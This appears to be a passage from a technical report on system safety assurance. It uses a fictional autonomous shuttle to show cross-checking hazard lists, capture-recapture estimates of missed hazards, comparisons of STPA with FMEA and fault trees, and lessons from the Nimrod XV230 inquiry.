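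Caseley and colleagues sorted their comparisons into four classes. In the easiest, the wording and meaning were equivalent. In another, the wording differed but the meaning was clearly the same. In a third, one entry corresponded to several. Entries in the last class had no counterpart. For example, only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. These are ordinary hazards, and both teams had experienced safety engineers.

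Hazard descriptions that seem to match can still differ in meaning. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other wrote "high audible noise level". Caseley and colleagues treat these as the same hazard, but point out that the second wording could also cover noise that gives away a unit's position to an enemy.

Twenty of the shuttle's scenarios match easily, and six more pairs are open to dispute. Two people judge these pairs without seeing each other's answers, asking whether the same controls would prevent both scenarios and whether the same indicator would reveal both. They agree that four pairs match and one doesn't, but disagree about the sixth. The operator treats the sixth pair as a difference because examining it unnecessarily would take an hour, while overlooking a real omission could lead to an injury. The lists therefore share 24 scenarios. Six appear only in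 the argument and 12 only on the second team's list.

In the defence project, one auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment, and another compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results. The contractors had revised their lists between the two comparisons, so the exercise doesn't show how often two auditors would agree about the same pair of lists.

Two teams can also match on a hazard but disagree about how serious it is. The contractors' final lists had 35 hazards in common, but the contractors gave only 23 of them the same severity. In two cases one contractor rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Some of the disagreements had good explanations, such as one design containing more toxic material. The shuttle's teams are analysing a single design, so they should investigate any large disagreement about severity before setting thresholds.

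### Sorting the differences

The operator can now sort its findings. The four false differences are the disputed pairs that both judges accepted as matches, so they are already among the 24 shared scenarios.

| Kind of difference | Example | Number | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | The assistant restarts the shuttle while somebody is touching it | 3 | Adds the hazard and a claim about it, and considers monitoring it at once |
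| Missing cause | The camera picture reaches the assistant two seconds late | 7 | Adds the cause under an existing claim and checks whether an indicator would reveal it |
| Missing control | The interlock that stops the shuttle from starting with a door open | 2 | Adds a claim that the control works, with an indicator |
| Monitoring gap | Wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance | 3 | Adds an indicator or records why it isn't worth having |
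| False difference | "Assistant replies late" and "control room takes over 10 seconds" | 4 pairs | Merges the entries and counts them once |
| Item missing from the reference | A diversion for roadworks takes the shuttle off its approved route | 6 | Keeps it in the argument if it still applies, and asks why the second team missed it |

The argument omits the 12 scenarios in the first three rows. The three monitoring gaps were visible before the check began.

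An item may be missing from the reference for a simple reason. For example, the second team might have visited in a week without roadworks. But the team missed six of the argument's 30 scenarios, or 20%, so there are probably other scenarios that are in neither the reference nor the argument.

With the new scenarios included, the list has 30 + 36 − 24 = 42 entries. If no existing indicator watches any of the 12 new scenarios, the coverage score falls:

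**before: 27 ÷ 30 = 90%**

**after: 27 ÷ 42 ≈ 64%**

The operator has to check whether the existing indicators already capture the effects of any missing causes. Low sun, for instance, could dazzle the front camera and delay pedestrian detection, and the indicator for pedestrian detection counts late detections whatever their cause. If that indicator would reveal three of the seven missing causes, coverage is 30/42, or 71%.

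Splitting scenarios would change the score, just as splitting the drone's claims would, so the operator should decide what counts as one entry before anyone calculates it. The operator should also publish the 12 omissions with the result, because a manager can act on an unmonitored interlock but can't tell from 64% alone what to fix.

### Repairing the argument and adding an indicator

The safety case needs a new claim to address the missing hazard: "The shuttle doesn't start moving while anyone is touching it." The existing claims about pedestrians can't support this one, because they concern people at a distance in front of the shuttle.

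Before choosing an indicator, the operator should see whether it can make the claim true by design. It could fit sensors along both sides of the shuttle and disable the resume command while they detect someone. That would be better than telling assistants to be careful, although they also need side-camera pictures in case a sensor misses something. The new part of the argument might look like this.

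- **Claim:** The shuttle doesn't start moving while anyone is touching it.
- **Supporting claim:** The side sensors detect a person or an object caught in a door.
- **Supporting claim:** The shuttle refuses the resume command while a side sensor detects something.
- **Supporting claim:** The assistant checks both side-camera pictures before sending the command.
- **Defeater:** Unless a strap is too thin for the sensors to detect.
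- **Evidence needed:** Trials with bag straps, coat hems and a child's mitten.

The interlock needs its own claim that the shuttle can't start in service with a door open. The workshop's yearly test is too infrequent to be the indicator for that claim, because somebody could leave the bypass key turned for months between tests. The operator could instead try to start the shuttle with a door open each morning at the depot, and keep it out of service if it moves.

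The side sensors and the assistant's check could both fail, so the operator also wants to know whether assistants still send dangerous commands. It assumes that the fleet receives about 50 resume commands a week and keeps the camera recordings. One complete indicator follows.

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle doesn't start moving while anyone is touching it |
| Measurement | Resume commands sent while the side-camera recording shows a person or their belongings in contact with the shuttle |
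| Threshold | None. A recording too dark or dirty to judge counts as a failed check |
| Owner | The safety manager, who isn't responsible for response times |
| Check interval | Every week for all commands, and on the same day after a complaint or injury |
| Action | Stop remote restarts across the fleet that day and send staff to restart shuttles on site. Resume remote restarts only after finding and correcting the cause |

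This is a leading indicator because it can reveal a dangerous command even if the shuttle refused it or the person stepped away unhurt. It counts commands rather than movements, so it will still record violations if the assistants have stopped looking, even when the shuttle refuses every unsafe command. A violation may therefore show that a supporting claim is false while the top claim is still true. In that case, the operator should attach the indicator to the claim about the assistant's check and count movements separately.

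Meeting a threshold of zero for a few weeks is only weak evidence of safety. Six weeks of recordings would cover about 300 commands. If none was dangerous and the commands are independent, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are dangerous, which could still mean about one dangerous command every two weeks.

The operator should also keep the owner from changing the threshold on their own. Leveson describes how, at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, somebody turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the chance of an early warning. Something similar could happen here if dirty cameras caused a failed check every week and a tired manager decided to allow five failed checks.

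### Monitoring before the revision

Revising the argument may take weeks, because the operator has to run trials with the new sensors and have somebody review the results. Passengers will be getting on and off the shuttle in the meantime, and the operator can start watching the recordings before the claim is finished.

The operator should start provisional monitoring as soon as it thinks the scenario is plausible and could seriously injure someone, if the shuttle remains in service and useful data are available. It can do this before everyone agrees whether the difference is a missing hazard or a missing cause. For the resume command, the operator could begin the same afternoon with last month's recordings, which would contain about 200 commands. This would also be a quick way to find out whether the scenario is more than a theoretical worry.

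But monitoring alone doesn't protect anybody. If the first bad reading could come from a shuttle running over a visitor, the operator should restrict the service before collecting data. It could stop remote restarts at passenger stops until the shuttle has side sensors, or put an attendant on board. Withdrawing the whole fleet would make less sense for a scenario that at worst leaves passengers waiting in the rain.

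A provisional check needs an owner, an action and an end date from its first day. On the end date, perhaps 30 days later, the operator has to revise the argument, extend the check with a written reason or show that the scenario can't occur. Without a date, the operator might watch recordings for years and never fit the sensors. The check should stay out of the coverage score until the claim exists, so that nobody mistakes the check for a finished repair.

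### Estimating what both teams missed

The two teams found 42 scenarios between them, but there may be others that neither found. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem, estimating the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the marked animals are probably about a fifth of the population. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the method to an 1896 study of fish and shows how it applies to any two searches for the same items.

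For the shuttle, the argument's 30 scenarios are the marked fish. The second team found 24 of them, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the scenarios that exist, then its 36 scenarios are 80% of the total:

**estimated total = 30 × 36 ÷ 24 = 45**

The teams found 42 of these, so they both missed about three.

This figure is less precise than it looks. Webster and Kemp calculate a full range of possibilities instead of a single estimate. For searches that stop after a set number of finds, their formula gives the average number missed as:

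**(6 + 1) × (12 + 1) ÷ (24 − 2) ≈ 4.1**

The standard deviation is 3.0, so the counts are compatible with either one or seven missed scenarios. The shuttle's teams listed everything they could find, and for searches of that kind the same approach gives a slightly lower average, about 3.8.

The estimate also depends heavily on the six disputed pairs. The estimated number missed would be 1.5 if the judges had accepted all six as matches, and 8 if they had rejected them all.

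Caseley and colleagues applied the simple formula to the defence contractors' lists. Halfway through the assessment, the lists had 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 on both. The estimated total was 67.5, which was 11.5 more than the 56 the contractors had found between them. At the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 on both, and the estimated total was 46.9, less than one more than the 46 the contractors had found.

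The improvement may well be real, since both contractors had kept working on their lists. But a different auditor did the second matching, and a more generous auditor would also have counted more hazards as shared. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and used the same technique, HAZOP, in which a team asks how a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. They could therefore easily have missed the same hazards.

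#### Why the estimate is probably too low

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 45 ordinary scenarios, plus ten that neither team could have found because nobody on either team had ever used a wheelchair. The teams would still find 30 and 36 scenarios with 24 in common, so the estimate would still be 45. But the true total would be 55, and the teams would have missed 13 scenarios instead of three.

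The same problem arises in a milder form whenever scenarios that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. Let *p* be the chance that the first team finds a particular scenario and *q* the chance that the second team does. With a true total of *N* and enough scenarios to smooth out luck:

**estimate ≈ N × (average p × average q) ÷ average of (p × q)**

If *p* and *q* are unrelated, the two averages cancel and the estimate is about right. If they rise and fall together, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, so the estimate is too low. In that case, both teams find the obvious scenarios, and the large overlap makes them think they have found nearly everything.

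Software engineers have studied this problem more closely than safety engineers, because they can plant a known number of defects in a document and compare the estimate with it. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of 1,000 simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of ten easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. The simple formula typically gave an estimate of 13 defects, which is 57% too low. When all 30 defects were easy, the typical error was 3%.

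Tests with real inspectors support this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from NASA professionals who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the study's standard, which included a typical error of no more than 20%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also attributes underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully satisfy.

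A more elaborate formula doesn't solve the problem when there are only two teams. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended an estimator that allows defects to differ in difficulty. But in El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation with 20 hard defects, that estimator's result was still 53% too low. Two lists probably contain too little information to show how hard the undiscovered items are. More independent teams would help, but few shuttle operators will pay for four hazard analyses.

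The estimate can also be too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who specialise in different types of defect find fewer in common, which would raise it. This could apply to the shuttle, because the second team used STPA and the team that wrote the argument apparently didn't. It would be unwise to assume that the two errors cancel out. Nobody can check the result against a known total, since even a shuttle's whole working life may not reveal every hazard.

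El-Emam and Laitenberger suggest using the estimate to decide whether to search again, and it is still useful for that. They found that with two inspectors, using a slightly corrected formula led to better decisions than never inspecting a document twice. For the shuttle, the correction only changes the estimated total from 45 to 44.9.

If the shuttle's teams had shared only 12 scenarios, the estimate would have been 90, and the operator would have had good reason to pay for another search. An estimate of three missed scenarios is a much weaker reason to stop searching, because two teams with the same blind spots could also produce it. The operator could at least ask wheelchair users and the hospital's porters what they have seen the shuttle do, since neither group helped write either list.

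## Side-by-side tests of hazard analyses and indicator sets

The fictional shuttle's second team found 12 scenarios that the safety argument had left out. Engineers have also applied different methods to the same real system, usually to find out whether STPA reveals hazards that older methods miss. These comparisons give an operator some idea of how much a second list might add. Their value depends on easily overlooked details, such as whether the second analyst had seen the first analysis and who decided that two entries meant the same thing.

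### A real event withheld from the analysts

A convincing way to test a hazard analysis method is to apply it to a system where something has already gone wrong, without telling the analysts what happened, and see whether they find it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, tried this with a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on STPA, describes the exercise as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident.

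The event was hard to find because no component failed. Steam drives a turbine, which drives the pump. An admission valve lets the steam in, and a governor valve controls the turbine's speed. A digital controller commands the governor valve, but it first needs an "enable" signal from a switch on the admission valve. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, plots the turbine's speed during the event and labels the enable signal "17%", which apparently means that the admission valve was already 17% open by then. Steam therefore seems to have reached the turbine before the controller could limit its speed, and the turbine accelerated towards the speed at which it trips.

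The STPA included an unsafe control action that fits this event, a command from the controller to open the governor valve further when the turbine is already running too fast. One of its listed causes is an enable signal that arrives too late because the switch is misaligned or set to respond at too wide an opening. This is a good result for STPA, because an analyst looking only for broken parts would have had no reason to list that cause.

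Thomas reports only how STPA did, so the other methods are harder to judge from this test. He also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and belonged to EPRI's team, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether the analysis matched the event. The slide with the matching cause lists 14 specific causes for this one command, including sensor failures, corrupted signals and the wrong type of fluid. A longer list is more likely to include an entry that resembles whatever happened.

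In 2013, Thomas and three colleagues described EPRI's work to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), suggests that the fault tree came fairly close. The team examined each method separately before considering how to combine them. For the coolant injection system, the analyst using fault trees started with the plant's safety functions and worked down to the components that the digital controller could affect. In his example, only the governor valve remained, which was the same valve the STPA had led to.

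At that point, an engineer following EPRI's guideline lists the ways the digital system could make the valve misbehave, using a new fault tree or another method. A good engineer might well have asked what would happen if the controller started late. STPA prompts that question explicitly, since "too late" is one of its categories. This advantage is real but limited, because an engineer following EPRI's guideline also had a chance of finding the accident.

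One event is also a very small sample. If a method finds one withheld event out of one, we can say with 95% confidence only that it would find more than 5% of such events. If it found ten out of ten, the figure would be 74%:

**0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74**

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran a more demanding test, though of techniques for predicting how operators will perform in an accident rather than of hazard analyses. Teams made predictions about actions that the organisers had defined beforehand, and real crews then carried out those actions in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. An independent group assessed the predictions against the simulator data. A test of hazard analyses could similarly have someone outside the project choose the withheld events and judge the matches.

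### Comparisons with an older analysis

In a simpler design, a team does an STPA of a system that other engineers have already analysed, then compares the results. In a well-known example, Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) compared STPA with the fault trees that engineers had used in certifying the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed spacecraft that carries supplies to the International Space Station for Japan's space agency, JAXA. According to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), Ishimatsu's team concluded that STPA had identified all the causes found by the traditional methods and some additional ones, including problems in software, system design and the integration of the parts.

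Sulaman and colleagues also summarise an aviation comparison. Fleming and colleagues used STPA on a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude when the usual separation rules would prevent it. They identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official documents. These specific requirements are more useful to an operator than a general statement that STPA found more, because someone can read each one and decide whether the procedure needs it.

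These studies share a weakness. Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who had earlier compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had invented STPA or helped to develop it. That doesn't make the 19 requirements wrong, but developers know their own method unusually well and have a reason to keep looking until they find something new with it.

A comparison can also favor the new method because the older analysis is incomplete. At the 2013 meeting, John Stetkar, an NRC adviser, warned EPRI's team against assuming that existing fault trees were complete. A fault tree might, for example, leave out the possibility that a normally open valve closes by itself, even though a fire could cause this. He had seen analysts omit failures that they thought unimportant without checking, and some of these turned out to matter. EPRI's fault-tree specialist agreed that fault trees weren't always complete,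 and said that analysts leave some things out to keep them manageable. If a new STPA finds one of these omissions, that helps the plant, but a new fault tree without the old shortcuts might have found it too.

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025), a study from Finland, avoids some of these problems because Koivisto works for a consultancy and had less of a stake in STPA. He analysed a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant. Used fuel stays hot for a long time, so the plant keeps it under water. If the main cooling fails and the water starts to boil away, operators can use the backup system to top up the pool. Koivisto compared his STPA with the plant's existing risk model, in which engineers had used FMEA to find equipment failures and a separate method to find operator errors.

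The FMEA covered 27 components and 40 ways they could fail, and the risk model included four operator errors. Koivisto reports that STPA could identify all 40 failures and produced scenarios similar to the four errors. Its scenarios for human error were more detailed than the risk model's. For example, the risk model had one entry, with one probability, for an operator who "fails to recognize the need to use" the system or fails to operate it. The STPA distinguished an operator who can't reach a valve because of flooding or radiation from one who connects the pump to an empty tank because of wrong instructions. These problems call for different remedies, such as a remotely operated valve for the first and better instructions for the second.

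Koivisto still concluded that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time it took. He thought FMEA was probably better suited to finding single failures, and that the most useful part of the STPA was its control diagram, which put information from many documents on one page. However, the cooling system isn't an ideal test of STPA because it is fairly simple and has no automatic control, so there is little opportunity to find the kind of software problem that occurred in the coolant injection system.

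The perfect match with the older model also calls for some caution. Koivisto did both the STPA and the comparison himself, and he doesn't describe any step to keep the existing model from influencing his analysis. He writes that STPA *could* identify the 40 failures, which doesn't show that all 40 were on a list before anyone looked at the FMEA. An analyst who writes "the valve doesn't open" can fairly claim to have covered a stuck valve, but whether this also covers a broken handle or a missing key is a matter of judgement.

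### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues designed their own comparison more carefully. They chose a car's collision-avoidance system, which uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles ahead, warns the driver, and then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sardar Sulaman had already published an STPA of the system. Armin Beer, who had 20 years of industrial experience, then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results. They didn't measure their time exactly but estimated that the two analyses took about equally long.

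Beer found 21 hazards and Sulaman found 22. Sulaman matched the two lists, and Beer reviewed the matches and found one more match. Two colleagues also checked the work. None of the four was an outsider, but the published table shows every match, and recounting them gives a different result from the paper's text.

| | According to the text | According to the table of matches |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13 | 11 STPA hazards, corresponding to 13 FMEA hazards |
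| Only in the STPA | 9 | 11 |
| Only in the FMEA | 8 | 8 |

The discrepancy arises because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. For example, one STPA entry about faulty vehicle sensors corresponds to an FMEA entry about the probability of a collision and another about the speed of the object ahead. The figure of nine in the text apparently comes from subtracting the 13 matched FMEA hazards from the 22 STPA hazards, although those 13 correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. The paper's percentages support the higher figure of 11. It classifies 18% of the hazards found only by STPA as problems in the interaction of components, which fits two out of 11 but no whole number out of nine.

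The level of detail matters even more than this mistake. Three of the 11 hazards found only by STPA involve the car braking when it shouldn't, and they differ in which part of the system sends the false signal. Two others involve the engine failing to reduce its torque, as does a third STPA entry that matches the FMEA. If an analyst merged the three braking hazards into one and the three torque hazards into another, STPA would have only seven hazards of its own, fewer than FMEA's eight. Merging entries in the FMEA might reduce that number too.

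Each analysis found serious problems that the other missed. Beer's FMEA ranks each failure by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The failure of the brakes to switch from automatic to manual control scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the joint highest score in the analysis, but the STPA has no counterpart to it. The STPA also has no counterpart to an attacker who imitates one of the sensors. Of the 11 hazards found only by STPA, Sulaman rated seven as catastrophic, three as moderate and one as negligible. The negligible one was a missing collision warning, because the automatic brakes should still stop the car. Leveson and Thomas would advise against relying on the brakes in this way.

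For hazards on both lists, STPA gave more detailed causes and more often included missing or delayed signals. An operator who wants indicators may find these causes more useful than an additional hazard, because a computer can measure a late signal.

Neither analyst classified any hazard as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but a driver who has had ten false warnings might well ignore the next one. The two analysts found 30 hazards between them. The capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 36 or 42, depending on the count of matches used, but neither estimate allows for a shared omission like this.

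### Does STPA find everything that other methods find?

Ishimatsu and colleagues' conclusion is an example of a broader claim that STPA finds a superset of what older methods find, meaning everything on their lists and more. Leveson and Thomas made much the same claim about the fault tree for TCAS II. The first half of it can be expressed as a number:

**share recovered = older method's items that STPA also found ÷ all the older method's items**

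For a superset, this has to be 100%. It is 44 out of 44 in Koivisto's study, counting his four similar operator errors as matches, but 13 out of 21, or 62%, in Sulaman and colleagues' study. The claim therefore can't be true of every STPA by a competent analyst.

A better analyst might have found some of the other eight hazards with STPA. For instance, the driver's use of the brake pedal is a command, so the analyst could have asked what happens if the car doesn't obey it. But the same is true of FMEA, since a better analyst might have asked what happens if each component sends a false signal. If the claim for STPA concerns only an ideal analyst, it is almost impossible to test, and a company that pays for a hazard analysis still gets only the list that a particular team managed to write in a few weeks.

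A second team will usually find something new whatever method it uses, so not every new item is evidence that STPA is the better method. Caseley and colleagues compared lists from two British defence contractors that both used HAZOP, and halfway through the project those lists differed about as much as Sulaman's and Beer's did.

| | Longer list's items missing from the other | Shorter list's items missing from the other |
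|---|---|---|
| Two contractors, both using HAZOP | 23 of 45 (51%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| STPA and FMEA of the braking system | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |

The comparison is rough because the contractors were offering different designs, which had some different hazards, and because each list had only five or six hazards of its own by the end of the project. But it shows that one analyst's list is weak evidence about a method. To separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it, a study would need at least two teams per method. If the two STPA teams differed from each other as much as they differed from the FMEA teams, the choice of method would explain little of the difference between the lists.

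Unequal effort causes a similar problem. The engineers who certified the Japanese spacecraft presumably stopped once they had met the safety requirements. A research team that analyzes the same design again with a new method sees it afresh and has a strong interest in the result. A fair comparison would give the fault-tree engineers the same extra weeks.

Some of the extra items may also be worth little. Koivisto found that the number of scenarios depended heavily on how willing the analyst was to combine similar causes, and that STPA had no built-in way to rank the scenarios. He considered this a particular problem for existing plants, whose owners probably can't fix everything. A study that reports 50 additional scenarios should therefore also report how many led somebody to change the design, add a check or at least investigate. Fleming and colleagues' 19 requirements come closer to this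 standard than a count of scenarios does.

It is easier to believe the weaker claim that STPA "can be more effective" than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. An NRC document makes this claim and cites research independent of STPA's developers. The claim fits the coolant injection event, where every part worked. It also fits Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, in which only STPA found hazards involving interactions between components that the other method missed, although there were just two of these.

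The methods also search in different ways, so each should find things the other misses. At the 2013 NRC meeting, the consultant Myron Hecht said that FMEA lets you say you have "touched every item", while a top-down analysis touches every concern. Sulaman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre (2007) that found a similar difference between FMEA and misuse cases, in which analysts start from descriptions of how people use a system and look for what could go wrong. Misuse cases were better at finding failures in users' interactions with the system, and FMEA at finding failures in its inner workings.

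It makes sense for an operator to check a safety argument with a method that the engineers who built it didn't use, even if that method is older and doesn't find everything. If the engineers built the argument for the braking system from Beer's FMEA, Sulaman's STPA would add 11 hazards. If they built it from the STPA, the FMEA would add eight, including the failure to switch to manual braking.

### Forty-three warning signs at a waterworks

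Once a hazard has been found, the operator also needs an indicator that would reveal it in service. The closest test of this comes from a waterworks in Cork, Ireland, that supplies 120,000 people. Ioannis Dokas describes it in *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis*, a 2014 report for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency. His method, EWaSAP, extends STPA to identify which observable signs would show that a cause is present or that a design assumption no longer holds, who could notice each sign, and whom they should tell.

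Dokas applied EWaSAP to the part of the works that disinfects the water with chlorine. An automatic unit adjusts the supply of chlorine gas according to the amount of chlorine left in the water, and a manager supervises it. The analysis started from the hazard that the process can't disinfect the water. It produced 43 warning signs, six of which were already in the plant's safety management system. The table shows those six next to some of the 37 new ones.

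| Already in the plant's system | New to the plant's system |
|---|---|
| Chlorine monitor reads below 0.45 mg/l | Chlorine monitor has no certificate from its last check |
| Pressure of a new gas drum is outside 3.5 to 6 bar | An inexperienced installer fitted the chlorine supply unit |
| Alarm stays silent when pressure has been low for 20 minutes | Manager's records show extra hours worked |
| No light on the "No Reserve" indicator | Manager has no record of recent training |
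| Flow meter reads zero | No visible disturbance where chlorine enters the water |
| Temperature is below freezing | Sensor has changed colour |

The existing signs all concern the state of equipment or the weather, and most come from an instrument or an alarm. Many of the new ones concern whether the instruments are reliable, or whether the manager is fit and trained to respond. The Norwegian barrier data also cover equipment more than people.

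The 37 new signs were missing from the written system, but the manager and staff already used them tacitly in their daily work, and so accepted them all as valid when Dokas discussed the results. This supports the method, since it recovered what experienced staff knew, but it also means that EWaSAP identified no signs they had never considered. Writing the signs down still has some value, because an experienced employee may have retired or be ill when one appears.

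A chlorine reading below zero, a blank display and a testing interval of more than six months also each appear twice in the list, under different causes. Removing these three repetitions leaves 40 signs, of which 34 are new. A stricter reader would also merge two entries about a damaged sensor.

The staff judged 14 signs important enough to add to the safety management system. If all 14 came from the 37 new ones, as seems likely, the plant adopted 38% of the new signs. This is probably the most informative number in the trial, because it reflects the judgement of people who would have to do the checking. But nobody followed the 14 signs for a few years to see whether they warned of a real problem, so the figure shows only how many the staff thought were useful.

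It is also unclear how many existing signs EWaSAP missed, because EPA's report doesn't give the total. The report states that the method identified the early warning signs that existed in the plant's system, which could mean all of them. For chlorination, EWaSAP missed none if the plant already had six signs, but half if it had 12. The comparison can therefore show that EWaSAP added signs, but not that an operator could safely replace the old list with the new one.

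The choice of hazard imposed another limit. Chlorine gas is poisonous, and a leak could kill a worker while the water remained safe to drink. None of the 43 signs is a measurement of chlorine in the air. The plant may well have had gas detectors in another part of its safety system, so this may not have been a gap in practice. But an operator who assumed the 43 signs were a complete list would have repeated the surveying firm's mistake with the charger.

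A second trial in the same project shows why a longer list of indicators helps only if people keep checking it. The researchers built an online system for reporting warnings and tested it at another waterworks, in County Limerick. Users worried that it would produce too much data, and some wondered whether a court could use the records after a disease outbreak. They used the system less over time and suggested rewards for reporting.

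Leveson's example from NASA raises the same issue on a larger scale. An analysis of the agency's safety organisation listed 250 organisational risks, but the space shuttle programme's 600 monthly metrics could all have concerned the same 20. Somebody would have to match each metric to a risk to find out how many risks the agency was monitoring.

None of these comparisons started from indicators derived from a safety argument. At Cork, Dokas compared his signs with those in the plant's safety management system, so his result doesn't apply directly to an operator that has worked through a safety argument claim by claim. Such an operator would probably have found some of the 37 signs already. For instance, the surveying firm's argument includes the defeater that the battery monitor is uncalibrated, and asking whether the chlorine monitor is calibrated would lead the operator to the missing certificate.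 An argument about clean water would be much less likely to lead the operator to a gas detector.

A waterworks would be a good place to test this. One team could derive indicators from a safety argument while another used EWaSAP. Both would have the same number of hours and no contact until they had submitted their lists. A third group could then check which indicators would have warned of past incidents that neither team had seen. Irish water authorities issued 43 boil-water notices in 2010 alone, so there would be plenty of incidents to use.

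## What accident investigations show about missing hazards and indicators

After a major accident, investigators can use the records to check whether the hazard was in the safety argument, what the operator was monitoring and how it responded to warnings. The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 is the most useful case, because the aircraft had a safety case and the inquiry examined it closely. The Texas City refinery explosion (2005), the Überlingen mid-air collision (2002) and a robotaxi accident in San Francisco (2023) show more about what operators choose to monitor than the Nimrod case does, and less about safety arguments.

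### Nimrod XV230 and hazard H73

Nimrod XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered RAF service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary.

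The fire started in a dry bay, a compartment that is beside a fuel tank but should contain no fuel. A duct through the bay carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to JPT's *Risk management*, the duct passed through the bottom of the bay, where fuel could pool, and close to pipes with many couplings that could leak. The manufacturer added an air-conditioning pack to the hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The refuelling equipment made it possible for the tanks' pressure relief valves to open in flight.

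Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling, with a leaking coupling as the second most likely source. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the crew couldn't reach the fire and that the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third in 2005. The hazard log listed the duct as H73, a potentially catastrophic fire hazard, so Haddon-Cave's remark that the case missed the key dangers does not mean that nobody had thought of it. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. BAE Systems had therefore finished work on between about 30% and 60% of the hazards, depending on how much the two groups overlapped.

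Haddon-Cave found that in 2004 BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then rated hazard H73 "Tolerable", which he considered plainly wrong. People had therefore identified this hazard but wrongly closed it.

Haddon-Cave wrote that a careful safety case would have identified and dealt with the fire risks from both the duct and the refuelling equipment. This suggests that the actual case overlooked the refuelling overflow, but he doesn't say in the executive summary whether the hazard log included it. If it didn't, the log listed the hazard but omitted one of its causes.

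The kind of cross-check that the shuttle operator carried out can miss a wrongly closed hazard. A second team studying the Nimrod might well have listed "leaking fuel ignites on the hot duct", and whoever matched the two lists would have found H73 and counted the hazard as shared. To catch the error, they would also have had to compare how each team rated the hazard and examine the evidence for closing it. The shuttle's teams looked for large disagreements about severity. The Nimrod case is a good reason to do the same for likelihood, and to treat an "open" hazard as unfinished work even when both lists include it.

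#### Why the fire seemed unlikely

George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable". According to Army Technology, he thought the grade should have been higher, which would have required further action. This supports Leveson's objection to low likelihood estimates, because the low estimate in this case ended the search for a remedy.

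Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is real evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without such a fire. If the risk per hour had stayed constant, one could say with 95% confidence only that it was below about 1 in 133,000:

**3 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 1 in 133,000 hours**

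However, the risk had not stayed constant. Flights before the refuelling modification provided no evidence about overflows during refuelling. If the fleet had flown only 100,000 of those hours with the new equipment, the limit for that hazard would have been higher, at about 1 in 33,000. The limit would have been higher still for flights that included refuelling, because they made up only part of those hours.

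The people writing the safety case seem to have spent much of their effort proving what they already believed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry described the work as an "archaeological" exercise, in which they dug up old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. An outside analyst could have started with the aircraft instead. Simply walking from bay to bay and checking which ones contained both fuel and something hot would have led to the duct.

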